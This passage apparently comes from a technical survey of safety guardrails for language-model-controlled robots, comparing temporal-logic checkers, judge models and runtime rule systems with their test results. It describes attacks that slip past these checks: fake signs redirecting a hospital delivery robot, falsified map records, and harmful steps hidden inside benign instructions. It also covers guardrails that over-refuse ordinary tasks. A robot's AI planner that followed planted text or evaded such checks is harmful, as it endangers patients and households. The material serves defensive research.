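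Operators can reduce these delays by signing alternatives in advance, such as two corridors or a substitute container. However, a false sign could then steer the robot from one approved option to another. Two corridors that lead to the same station add little risk, because the medicine arrives at the right place either way. Allowing two destinations adds much more risk, so it makes sense to approve alternative routes more freely than alternative destinations. The mission can also require more than one person's approval for actions such as opening a restricted door or handling a hazardous substance.

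An attacker can also delay the robot without causing the planner to propose a forbidden action. If a sign causes the planner to wait until after 14:30, the gate has no forbidden action to refuse, and the mission expires. Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs don't guarantee that the robot will make progress.

Some attacks involve no rival instruction. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) falsified a few of the records that describe a robot's surroundings to its planner, to try to make it choose the wrong object or destination. A filter that searches for suspicious commands could easily miss this, while comparing each call with the mission catches any that names the wrong station. But the comparison can't catch a falsified record of where the right station is, or swapped labels on the map.

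The gate can compare the destination in a call to goto with the mission, but a robot that writes its own control program may send a stream of speeds to the wheels without specifying a destination. The conversion software would then have to estimate where the robot is heading, and any error would carry over into the authorisation decision. For such robots, a signed mission probably works best if the planner must still use fixed skills for the actions that matter most, such as entering a room or handing over a package.

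### Using a second model as the judge

A strict comparison can also block harmless variations. If the planner writes "Nurse Station 101" and the mission contains "Station 101", the gate will block the trip unless the software has converted both names to the same identifier. Two defences for software agents combine fixed rules with a language model to try to handle such cases.

In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner that sees only the user's instruction produces a reference set of actions. The system first checks whether each proposed action exactly matches one in the set, then uses a model to judge those whose arguments differ. The operator doesn't have to confirm a mission, but the separate planner may misread the request, and nobody will notice unless a person reviews its output.

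*SIEVE* (2025) compares each action with a graph of intended steps. An action passes if it matches exactly one available step and every argument specified for that step has the expected value. Any other action goes to a second layer, which judges its meaning. The graph also stores the results of earlier steps, so the system can check values that were unknown at the start. A hospital robot could use this to confirm that it is picking up a package from the shelf where it found it. But if the camera had misread the shelf label, the stored value would also be wrong.

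Letting a model settle the differences is riskier on a robot that reads signs. The model would have to judge changes like the one from Station 101 to Station 103, and the notice provides a believable reason to accept that change. If the model sees the notice, it may be misled just as the planner was.

Other researchers have used language models to check robot plans for ordinary mistakes. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, gave a judge model a stated goal and a list of actions, and asked it to flag unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps. They tested four models on 100 recordings of people controlling a simulated household robot. In a single pass, the judges found 68–80% of the errors, and 85–100% of their flags were correct. A simple rule-based checker found only 22%. That checker had no signed mission to compare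 the actions with, so its result is weak evidence of how well a gate like AuthGuard-R would work.

These judges saw no images, so a sign could not influence them directly. The people in the recordings made careless mistakes, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task, and the best judge missed a fifth of them. An attacker can choose an off-task action that looks reasonable, which would probably be harder to catch. The judges also flagged some useful actions, such as picking up the same plate a second time while setting a table. On plans with fewer real errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

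*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) adds a formal description of the task. A language model translates the request into linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences. For making tea, the formula requires that the robot eventually heats the water, adds the tea and serves it. The model then examines each action alongside the actions around it and decides whether to keep it, move it, remove it or add a missing step. The tea formula forbids nothing, so a plan that also filmed a private office would satisfy it, and catching the filming would depend entirely on the model's judgement. Because the model can also add steps, a robot under attack would need another check on the corrected plan.

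A judge that compares actions only with the robot's own plan can't detect when that plan departs from the operator's task. *Do What You Say* (2025) samples several possible action sequences and uses a vision-language model to find one whose outcome matches the robot model's written plan. This helps when the robot moves differently from what it planned. But if the plan says to deliver to Station 103 and the operator authorised a different destination, the same check would help the robot reach the wrong station.

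A second call to a model may not provide an independent check. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system for taking apart electric-vehicle batteries in which the same model checks the candidate plans using the original context, so false text in that context would also reach the checker. The system that Nagaraja and colleagues attacked has the same weakness, because its verifier and planner read a shared context. A second call can still help. In the fruit-sorting experiments by Samarakoon and colleagues, it helped against most of the printed notes, but a few still worked even though none had been designed to fool the second call.

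Fixed rules also require less computation. Wang and colleagues found that purely rule-based guardrails added almost none, while those that used language models for their checks added the most. AuthGuard-R can verify the signature once per mission, and most later checks on an action are simple lookups and numerical comparisons.

A robot could use both rules and a model to check its actions, as long as the model can't approve an action that the rules refuse. The model might still stop an action that the rules accept, such as a trip to the wrong one of two permitted stations. It would also stop some legitimate deliveries, and the operator would have to deal with each one.

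## Checking a whole plan against safety rules in temporal logic

Some plans are harmful only because of the order of their steps. Suppose staff must disinfect a hospital robot at a cleaning point before it visits an isolation ward. If the robot goes to the ward first, it may bring an infection to patients who can't fight one. A list of permitted calls would allow the two trips in either order, and so would a signed mission unless it included a condition on their order.

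Linear temporal logic (LTL), which VerifyLLM uses to describe tasks, can also express safety rules about sequences of actions. Once a rule is in LTL, an ordinary program can test any plan against it without a language model and give the same answer every time. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) counts this among the most rigorous defences for these robots. Most of the difficulty is in turning an English rule into the right formula.

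### Reading a rule

An LTL formula is built from propositions, statements that are true or false at each point in a plan. For the hospital robot, let w mean "the robot is in the isolation ward", c "the robot is at the cleaning point" and m "the robot is in the MRI room", where its metal parts would be dangerous. Formulas also use ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and four operators that refer to time.

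| Formula | Reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later point |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later point |
| X p | next p | p holds at the next point |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every point before that |

"Never enter the MRI room" becomes G ¬m. "Stay out of the ward until you have been to the cleaning point" becomes (¬w U c) ∨ G ¬w, meaning that the robot stays out of the ward until it has been to the cleaning point, or stays out altogether. The shorter formula ¬w U c looks right on a quick reading, but it also requires the robot to reach the cleaning point at some time. It would therefore block most of the robot's work, including an ordinary delivery to Station 101 that goes nowhere near the ward or the cleaning point.

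### From a formula to an automaton

Standard software converts an LTL formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton starts in one state and reads which propositions are true after each step of the plan. Some of its states are accepting, and a plan passes if it ends in one of them. The two hospital rules together, G ¬m ∧ ((¬w U c) ∨ G ¬w), need three states:

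- Uncleaned is the starting state and is accepting. Reaching the cleaning point leads to Cleaned, and entering the ward or the MRI room leads to Broken.
- Cleaned is accepting. Only entering the MRI room leads out of it, to Broken.
- Broken is not accepting, and nothing leads out of it.

The table runs two four-step plans through this automaton. They contain the same calls in a different order.

| Step | First plan | State afterwards | Second plan | State afterwards |
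|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto pharmacy desk | Uncleaned | goto pharmacy desk | Uncleaned |
| 2 | pick package | Uncleaned | pick package | Uncleaned |
| 3 | goto cleaning point | Cleaned | goto isolation ward | Broken |
| 4 | goto isolation ward | Cleaned | goto cleaning point | Broken |

The first plan passes, but the second fails at step 3, and the checker can report this before the robot moves. Under the shorter formula, Uncleaned would not be an accepting state, so a plan that stopped after step 2 would fail too.

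The automaton can use only the propositions that other software gives it. To check a plan in advance, that software has to predict what each skill will change. If it checks only the destination of each goto call, it will miss a route to the ward that passes through the MRI room.

### Safety Chip and rules that an expert approves

*Plug in the Safety Chip*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Raman and colleagues, presents an early guardrail of this kind. A person writes each rule in English. GPT-4 finds the places and objects that the rule mentions, matches them to a fixed vocabulary, and translates the rule into LTL. An expert then checks the formula. The software joins the approved formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton, and uses it to test each action that the planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it. A language model then explains the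 reason so that the planner can choose again, but it plays no part in testing the action.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that even experts can check an LTL formula more easily than they can write one.

The tests used simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms. The other included rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The table gives the share of runs that broke no rule and the share that finished the task.

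| Planner | Room rules: none broken | Room rules: task finished | Object rules: none broken | Object rules: task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| GPT-4 with expert-worded rules in its prompt | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked by an expert | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

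The expert's check improved both safety and task completion. On the room rules, it raised completion from 76% to 98%, because mistranslated formulas had been blocking legitimate work as well as letting violations through.

The researchers then gave Spot, a four-legged robot, two tasks with up to ten rules each. With Safety Chip, the robot broke no rules and completed the task in 98% of runs. A planner with the rules in its prompt had the same completion rate but followed the rules in only 34% of runs, and in no run with more than five rules. In three further tests, the task itself contradicted the rules. The robot with Safety Chip aborted, while the other planners continued and broke the rules.

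A current planner would probably follow written rules better than GPT-4 did. Safety Chip's guarantee depends on correct formulas rather than on how well the planner follows rules, and the Spot tests assumed that the formulas were correct and the hardware had no faults. Nobody attacked the planner in any of the tests.

### SELP and rules taken from the command

*SELP*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, replaced the expert's check with a vote among translations. The system has a language model rephrase the operator's command 20 times and samples 10 LTL translations of each version. It groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, so formulas with the same meaning count together even if they look different, and takes its translation from the largest group. This raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone navigation commands and from 87.4% to 95.2%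 on commands for a robot arm.

The vote helps if the model is usually right and its mistakes differ from one another. If the model misreads a phrase in the same way most of the time, as it easily could with "until", the vote selects the wrong formula.

SELP also applies the formula while the planner is choosing its next step. In one example, the planner gives location A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The automaton shows that no acceptable plan can continue from A, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales B and D to 0.76 and 0.16. The planner then chooses again. This method requires access to the planner's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their models.

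The resulting plans satisfied the whole command in 95.2% of the drone tasks and 93.6% of the arm tasks. On the same tests, the rates were 84.4% and 73.2% for Safety Chip, and 37.6% and 30.8% for GPT-4 alone. Some of SELP's advantage came from training its planner on tasks of this kind. Without that training, it scored 77.8% and 81.4%, which is lower than Safety Chip on the drone tasks. The comparison may also understate Safety Chip's performance, because Wu and colleagues don't mention an expert checking its formulas in their description of it.

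Automata can become large even with a few rules. The automata for the drone tasks averaged 354 states and about 21,000 transitions. An exhaustive search for a valid plan often exceeded its five-minute limit, while SELP averaged 6.4 seconds per plan and Safety Chip averaged 28.1 seconds.

SELP's rules come from the operator's command. If the command is honest and the translator receives only that command, the rules could help catch plans misled by false signs. "Deliver to Station 101" would require the robot to reach Station 101 eventually, so a plan that went only to Station 103 would fail. A plan that visited both stations would pass unless the command forbade the second one. If the command is harmful, the formula will require the harm. Wu and colleagues did not test false signs or harmful commands.

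### RoboGuard

Standing safety rules, written before any command arrives, avoid this dependence on the operator. RoboGuard, first released in 2025, uses such rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the journal version, divide the work into two stages. The first writes formulas for the robot's current surroundings, and the second applies them to the plan. The whole procedure has four steps:

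1. Before deployment, engineers write general safety rules in ordinary language and describe the robot.
2. During operation, a separate language model receives the rules, the description and the current semantic map. It reasons step by step about which objects and places each rule applies to, then writes the rules as LTL formulas.
3. A program converts the formulas into an automaton and tests the planner's proposed plan.
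4. If the plan breaks a formula, the program looks for one that breaks none and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

Suppose one rule requires the robot to avoid hazardous areas, and the map records a chemical spill in region 2. The separate model might translate the rule into G ¬(robot in region 2). Once staff clean up the spill and the map is updated, the model would no longer derive that formula from the same rule. In Safety Chip, the expert would have had to approve a new formula after each such change.

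In this design, the model that writes the formulas does not receive the operator's prompt, so a malicious prompt that makes the planner produce a harmful plan does not affect the rules. The protection is weaker against a false sign that ends up as a label in the semantic map, because the formula-writing model takes the map as input.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that if the formulas are correct for the current scene, the second stage will produce a plan that is safe according to those formulas. The theorem doesn't establish that the first stage wrote the right formulas, that the map is accurate, or that each skill works as described. It also doesn't guarantee that the operator's task will get done, since the closest safe plan may leave out the main part of the task.

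RoboGuard was tested on 70 harmful prompts in three kinds of environment, with goals that included harming people and blocking emergency exits. The prompts attacked the planner directly and involved no signs.

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No guardrail | 92.3% |
| RoboGuard | 2.3% |
| RoboGuard, attacker can see its internals | 5.2% |
| Separate comparison, with step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
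| Separate comparison, without step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% |

The automaton works the same way in the last two rows, so the threefold difference between them comes from the quality of the formulas, which is where the risk lies.

RoboGuard left the robot's performance on ten safe tasks unchanged. This is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to measure a false positive rate of a few percent. Across simulated experiments and tests on a real robot combined, RoboGuard reduced unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%.

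### SafePlan and logic that a language model checks

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation of temporal logic but has a language model do the checking. It first screens the operator's request in three layers, which look for conflicts with the law and social norms, with the organisation's policies, and with the safety of the people involved. A request goes through unless a layer forbids it.

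A model writes the conditions that the task must meet. Some must hold throughout, such as that no object disappears. Others must hold before or after a particular action. Before a pick-up, for example, the robot must be at the object's location with nothing in its grip. A second model uses these conditions to write the robot's program. A model then checks the program up to three times, using the same kind of reasoning that produced the conditions. Because a model does this check rather than an automaton, it can misread a program that breaks the conditions and approve it.

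On 621 written requests, of which 494 were unsafe, the screening cut the share of unsafe requests that GPT-4o accepted from 74.29% to 6.28%. It also cut the share of safe requests accepted from 100% to 61.42%. For safe navigation requests, the kind a delivery robot mostly receives, acceptance fell to 43.8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted more of the safe requests (70.87%) but also slightly more of the unsafe ones (7.09%). Its overall accuracy was 88.4%, compared with the 79.5% that rejecting every request would have scored on this set.

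Obi and colleagues also tested the checks on 18 simulated tasks that often caused planners to make ordinary mistakes, such as using an object that wasn't there. With GPT-4o, the average success rate rose from 22% to 95%, counting a correctly blocked program as a success. SafePlan scored 100% on the tasks with missing objects without running any programs.

### Wrong formulas in RoboGuard

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard and SafePlan with their own system, RuleGraph. They traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to an incorrect formula.

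One instruction combined a harmless request, to put an oven mitt on the counter, with a harmful one that would leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's model generated G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot to switch the oven off. The second stage applied the formula exactly, so it allowed the dangerous plan and would have blocked a plan to make the kitchen safe by switching the oven off.

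In another case, the attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector by moving it to a closet shelf. The model's formulas prohibited switching the detector off but not removing it. Another formula required the detector to end up on the closet shelf, so the attacker's goal became one of the safety rules. SafePlan also failed, because its screening classified the request as a routine inspection and its later stages adopted the move as the task's goal.

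RoboGuard's formula-writing model isn't supposed to receive the operator's prompt, so it is unclear why its formula required the closet shelf, the place the attacker had chosen. Something in the map may have suggested the shelf, or the version that Taheri and colleagues ran may have given the model the prompt, in which case their results would understate how well the original design works. The oven formula, by contrast, is simply a mistake.

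### Refusing only the harmful part

The oven instruction also shows a problem with rejecting a plan as a whole. SafePlan noticed the hazard and refused everything, including the harmless request about the mitt. RuleGraph tries to drop only the harmful part:

1. It replaces vague references in the instruction with particular objects from the semantic map, then splits the instruction into parts.
2. A language model judges each part in the context of the whole. If two harmless parts are dangerous together, it removes as few as it can to break the combination.
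3. Another model call derives a safe goal from the remaining parts. If no safe goal exists, RuleGraph refuses the instruction.
4. For each relevant safety rule, RuleGraph makes a separate plan that reaches the goal and keeps that rule. A program checks that each plan is physically possible, and a language model judges whether it keeps the rule.
5. RuleGraph merges the plans in pairs, checking each new plan against the rules of both, until one plan satisfies every rule.

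In one of Taheri and colleagues' examples, the robot is told to tidy a living room, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph removes the bottle from the goal and keeps the rest. Three rules remain relevant, each protecting an object in the room, so RuleGraph makes three plans and merges them into one.

Making a new plan matters because deleting a bad step can break the steps after it. If a guardrail removed only a pick-up, the robot would later try to put down an object it wasn't holding. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes another way to avoid refusing everything, a system called SAFER in which a second language model adds safety checks to the plan so that the robot can keep working.

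Taheri and colleagues first compared the methods on the 70 harmful behaviours from the RoboGuard study, with newly generated attack prompts. These instructions had no legitimate part, so the correct response was always to refuse. Every column except the last shows results with GPT-4o. "One plan with a judge" means a model wrote a single plan and revised it after criticism from another model call.

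| Method | Attack success | Handled correctly | Attack success, attacker sees internals | Attack success with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.57% | 1.43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One plan with a judge | 4.29% | 87.14% | 5.71% | 2.86% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 82.86% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 94.29% | 8.57% | 7.14% |
| RuleGraph | 0.00% | 98.57% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

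The defended systems differ by only a few cases. RoboGuard let through four attacks out of 70, or seven when the attacker could see its formulas and look for hazards they didn't cover. RuleGraph let through none, but the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 4%.

The second test used 97 longer instructions. Most hid one attack among legitimate requests, and the rest were pure attacks. A mixed instruction counted as handled correctly only if the robot's plan completed every legitimate part and left out the harmful one. The last column covers harmless plans that were incomplete or wrong, and complete refusals of instructions that had a legitimate part.

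| Method | Attack success | Handled correctly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One plan with a judge | 14.43% | 18.56% | 67.01% |
| RoboGuard | 9.28% | 16.49% | 74.23% |
| SafePlan | 5.15% | 19.59% | 75.26% |
| RuleGraph | 0.00% | 83.51% | 16.49% |

Taheri and colleagues wrote these 97 instructions themselves to test the problem that RuleGraph was meant to solve, which favours their system. They also describe RoboGuard and SafePlan as accepting or rejecting each instruction as a whole. Such a system can't handle a mixed instruction correctly, so its score depends mostly on how many pure attacks the set contains. RoboGuard's original design includes a step that repairs unsafe plans, but in this comparison its final decision was only to commit to the plan or reject it, so the 16.49% is weak evidence of what the full design could achieve.

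The gap still matters to users, because a robot that refuses a whole morning's instructions over one bad item is safe but not very useful. When the researchers replaced RuleGraph's many plans with a single plan that had to satisfy all the rules, it still handled 67.01% of the instructions correctly, and the attack success rate was 2.06%. So most of the improvement over the other methods seems to come from splitting the instruction and planning towards a safe goal. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, though the researchers report no such test for the other methods.

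RuleGraph gives up the formal guarantee to get these results. Its rules are English sentences, and a language model judges whether a plan follows them. The judge doesn't see the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so it can't be swayed by it. But the stages are not fully independent, because RuleGraph discards any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. If the first judge wrongly accepts a harmful part, this step could remove the rule that would have caught it later.

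It also needs far more computation than RoboGuard, which writes its formulas in one call. With eight relevant rules, merging in pairs can take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 rounds of planning, each with up to seven attempts. If every attempt needs one call to write the plan and one to judge it, the total can reach 210 model calls, even if the goal doesn't change. Taheri and colleagues don't report planning times.

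RuleGraph builds the plan itself and has no separate planner to check. The tests also put every attack in the instruction, so they don't show what would happen if false text in the scene changed the map that RuleGraph's models read.

### Making the formulas more reliable

A system could combine partial completion with formal checking by splitting the instruction as RuleGraph does and then testing the final plan with an automaton. It would still need correct formulas. Expert approval is the only method here that achieved a perfect record, in tests with a small number of fixed rules, but an expert can't approve formulas that a model rewrites whenever the map changes.

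Templates would reduce how much an expert has to approve. The expert could check a general formula, such as "never leave this appliance on with its door open", once, and the model would only choose the template and fill in the appliance. The model could still choose the wrong template or object, but it couldn't change "on" to "off" in the formula. SafeGate, the later system by the SafePlan team, works roughly like this. Obi and colleagues wrote a library of hazard templates based on a safety standard for personal care robots, and a language model links each hazard it finds to a template and fills in the objects.

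Engineers could also test each new formula on a few short plans whose correct verdict they already know. A plan that switches the oven off and does nothing else should pass. The oven formula would have rejected it, so engineers would have found the mistake before the robot used the rule. The same kind of test would expose the faulty "until" formula, which rejects an ordinary delivery to Station 101. These tests take little effort, but they find only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

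Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones. Obi and colleagues object that checking plans against formulas catches only what the engineers thought to specify. When SafeGate finds a hazard that matches no template, it blocks the command, prompts the user to add a template, and pauses the task until someone does.

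## Checking each action against rules while the robot works

A program can confirm that a plan switches the stove off after switching it on, but not that the stove will actually be off. The gripper may slip on the knob, a person may turn the stove back on, or the robot may leave to handle a new request while the water heats. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025) describe a household robot that has started cooking dinner when it receives a second task, such as fetching a package from the front porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on.

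A check just before each action can use information that didn't exist when the robot made its plan, such as the stove's current state, what the robot has done so far (including steps that failed), and how long a condition has lasted. Duration matters because a stove left on unattended is usually harmless for two minutes but may start a fire after an hour.

However, such a check runs only when the planner proposes an action. If a single goto call takes 15 minutes, the robot will break the 10-minute rule before the next check. A rule about elapsed time therefore also needs a timer that can interrupt an action.

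### AgentSpec and rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one prevents water damage:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the condition refers to a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Suppose the planner's steps are to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The first four steps don't trigger the rule. Before the fifth, the software finds that the laptop isn't on the list and stops the robot.

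A stove rule could use the same format. The trigger would be a goto call, the condition would be that the stove is on and the destination is outside the kitchen, and the response would be to switch the stove off first. AgentSpec can also trigger a rule when the robot's surroundings change or when the planner reports that it has finished, which would be a good time to check the stove again.

The researchers wrote 12 rules for 250 hazardous tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks. Without the rules, the robot carried out 28.57% of the tasks that posed a fire hazard, 68.75% of those that damaged property and 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, although one category was already at zero without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking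 the rules' conditions took about a millisecond, compared with 9.82 seconds for an average run.

These results show that the language can express useful rules and that the software enforces them. They are weaker evidence of how many hazards an engineer would anticipate, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. The pouring rule alone covers 96 of the 250 cases.

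### RoboSafe and conditions written by a model

*RoboSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model, separate from the planner, to write conditions while the robot works. A Python interpreter then runs them. Some look back over the robot's past actions, and others look ahead to the next one. In one of the test tasks, the robot turns on a stove and then picks up a knife to slice an apple. With a two-step limit on the stove, which is another of the paper's examples, a decision would go like this:

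1. Before the robot starts, the model reads the instruction and writes an obligation: after turning the stove on, the robot must turn it off within two steps.
2. The planner turns the stove on, which activates the obligation. RoboSafe keeps a record of the steps that follow.
3. If the limit passes and the stove is still on, the backward condition detects a violation. RoboSafe inserts an action to turn the stove off, then returns to the original plan.
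4. For the next action, such as slicing the apple, the model lists the visible objects and properties such as sharpness. It retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of safe and risky actions.
5. Guided by those cases, the model writes conditions for this action in this scene. If any of them detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the action. Otherwise the robot slices the apple.

In step 4, a case's relevance depends 60% on how similar the actions are and 40% on how similar the situations are, with an adjustment so that the more common safe cases don't crowd out the risky ones. RoboSafe has two other kinds of backward condition. A prerequisite requires an earlier action, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on, and an adjacency condition requires one action to follow another immediately.

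A two-step limit on the stove would make it hard to boil water. Because a step can last a second or several minutes, a useful rule would have to count time as well as steps.

The backward conditions also come from the operator's instruction. If the operator asks for a mug and a false sign leads the robot to turn on the stove, nothing in the instruction would prompt the model to write a rule about the stove. The forward check might still catch the action, but the main tests don't cover this case because they put the hazard in the instruction.

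Those tests used SafeAgentBench with three planners, all running on GPT-4o. The comparison included ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action; the POEX study's defence, which adds safety rules to the planner's prompt; GuardAgent, a guardrail designed for software agents; and AgentSpec. The table averages the results over the three planners. The last column gives the share of long tasks where the robot's plan met every rule about order and timing.

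| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| POEX defence | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe stopped almost as many hazards as RoboSafe but also blocked most of the ordinary work. On the long tasks, which include hazards like the forgotten stove, RoboSafe did much better than the others, but almost two thirds of the tasks still had no safe plan. When the attacker put the harmful instruction in a role-playing story, the robot carried out 5.2% of the hazardous tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 86.9% without a guardrail.

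The paper gives a runtime of 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe and 0.13 seconds without it. A vision-language model writes conditions before every action, which should take longer than the extra 0.02 seconds, so the measurement probably covers only running the finished conditions.

### What each kind of rule misses

AgentSpec let through no hazards in its own tests but 66.2% in RoboSafe's, although both used tasks from the same benchmark. The rules probably account for much of the difference, since a hand-written rule does nothing about a hazard its author didn't consider. RoboSafe also had an advantage, because its memory started with eight cases based on a training portion of SafeAgentBench. An independent comparison by Wang and colleagues found more severe weaknesses in both systems. AgentSpec let most attacks through, and RoboSafe blocked most attacks but also most safe instructions.

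Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 language model write AgentSpec rules from ten safety guidelines and 25 examples. They report a precision of 95.56%, which would mean that nearly all of the rules' interventions were correct, and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules caught about seven in ten hazards. But their results table gives 95.56% as the share of hazards stopped, and the two descriptions can't both be right.

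In one mistake, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring into a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. In another, a rule failed to classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

A person could catch the houseplant mistake by reading the rule before the robot uses it, which AgentSpec allows. RoboSafe adds new conditions to its memory if they run without an error. Such a condition can still be wrong, and RoboSafe may then retrieve it to guide later decisions.

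### Acting before the limit

A rule that takes effect after ten minutes is too late if the robot needs three minutes to get back to the stove. ProbGuard tries to intervene earlier. It describes the robot's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It learns from records of earlier runs how often the robot moves from one situation to another, and uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe.

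In an invented example, a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. In 90% of earlier runs, it switched the stove off before leaving. In the other 10%, it left the stove on, and 70% of those runs ended safely. The chance of staying safe is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 while the robot is in the kitchen, and it falls to 0.70 if the robot leaves with the stove on. If ProbGuard is set to intervene when the chance drops below 0.80, it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves with the stove on.

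In household tests of ProbGuard, prompting the planner to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its level without monitoring. The strictest setting, which halted the robot, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

The method depends on future runs resembling the earlier ones. A planner that follows a false sign may leave the kitchen in situations where it almost never did before, and the calculated chance of staying safe would then be too high.

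### Action contracts

An action contract states what must be true before, during and after an action. SafeGate, which screens commands for hazards, also writes a contract for each task that it authorises. The contract has three kinds of condition:

- A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the stove must be off before the robot leaves the kitchen.
- An invariant must hold throughout the task, such as keeping towels away from a lit burner.
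- An abort condition describes a danger that requires an immediate halt, such as smoke.

SafeGate first simulates the plan symbolically and checks every predicted state. While the robot works, it checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and SafeGate blocks every later action. This prevents a compromised planner from overriding the halt, but it also prevents the robot from switching off the stove that caused it.

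Obi and colleagues report strong results for SafeGate, but mostly for its screening of commands before the robot moves. SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. In 30 simulated hazardous scenarios, it blocked every command before execution, so these scenarios did not test the runtime checks. The researchers describe those checks as useful on a real robot but give no numbers.

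*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether an action had its intended effect. Its contracts list the conditions for using a skill, the skill's effects, the evidence needed to confirm those effects, and what the robot may do after an interruption. If the robot commands a stove to switch off and receives an acknowledgement, the shutdown still counts as unconfirmed until a sensor shows that the stove is off.

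The right next step depends on the evidence. If the sensor shows that the stove stayed on, the robot may try again, provided the contract allows it. If the stove was off and someone has since turned it on, the robot has to restore the earlier state. If there is no reading, it has to look again or stop. Repeating an action without checking is a small risk with a stove knob but a larger one with medicine, because a patient might receive a dose twice.

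In simulations, the system completed all 14 test conditions it was supposed to, without making any forbidden calls. It also made all three repairs required in the household tests. These tests covered faults such as missing sensor evidence, which is a different problem from an attacker who can falsify the evidence.

### Choosing a response after a rejection

A whole-plan check can reject a plan before the robot moves. An action check may intervene when the robot is already halfway through the plan, so the guardrail also has to deal with whatever the robot is holding. AgentSpec's rules can stop the robot, run a predefined action instead, have the language model decide again, or ask the user.

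Suppose the robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the table when a false sign redirects it to another room. A guardrail rejects the new destination. Simply stopping could still be dangerous, because the robot would be standing in the kitchen holding the hot pan at about the height of a child's face.

The safety of a stop also depends on its type. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the three categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. Cutting the power could make a robot drop a pan if its gripper needs power to hold on. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

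Even a controlled stop has to suit what the robot is carrying. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fixed arm carried liquid. Accounting for the liquid's motion lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

RoboSafe's test on a real arm illustrates the problem. The planner was supposed to pick up a knife and swing it around. RoboSafe stopped the arm before the swing, but left it holding the knife. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) deals with a related failure, in which a robot abandons a prohibited task and drops the bottle in its hand. The method trains the robot model to keep holding the object. That works for a bottle, but a robot holding a hot pan would still need to put it down safely.

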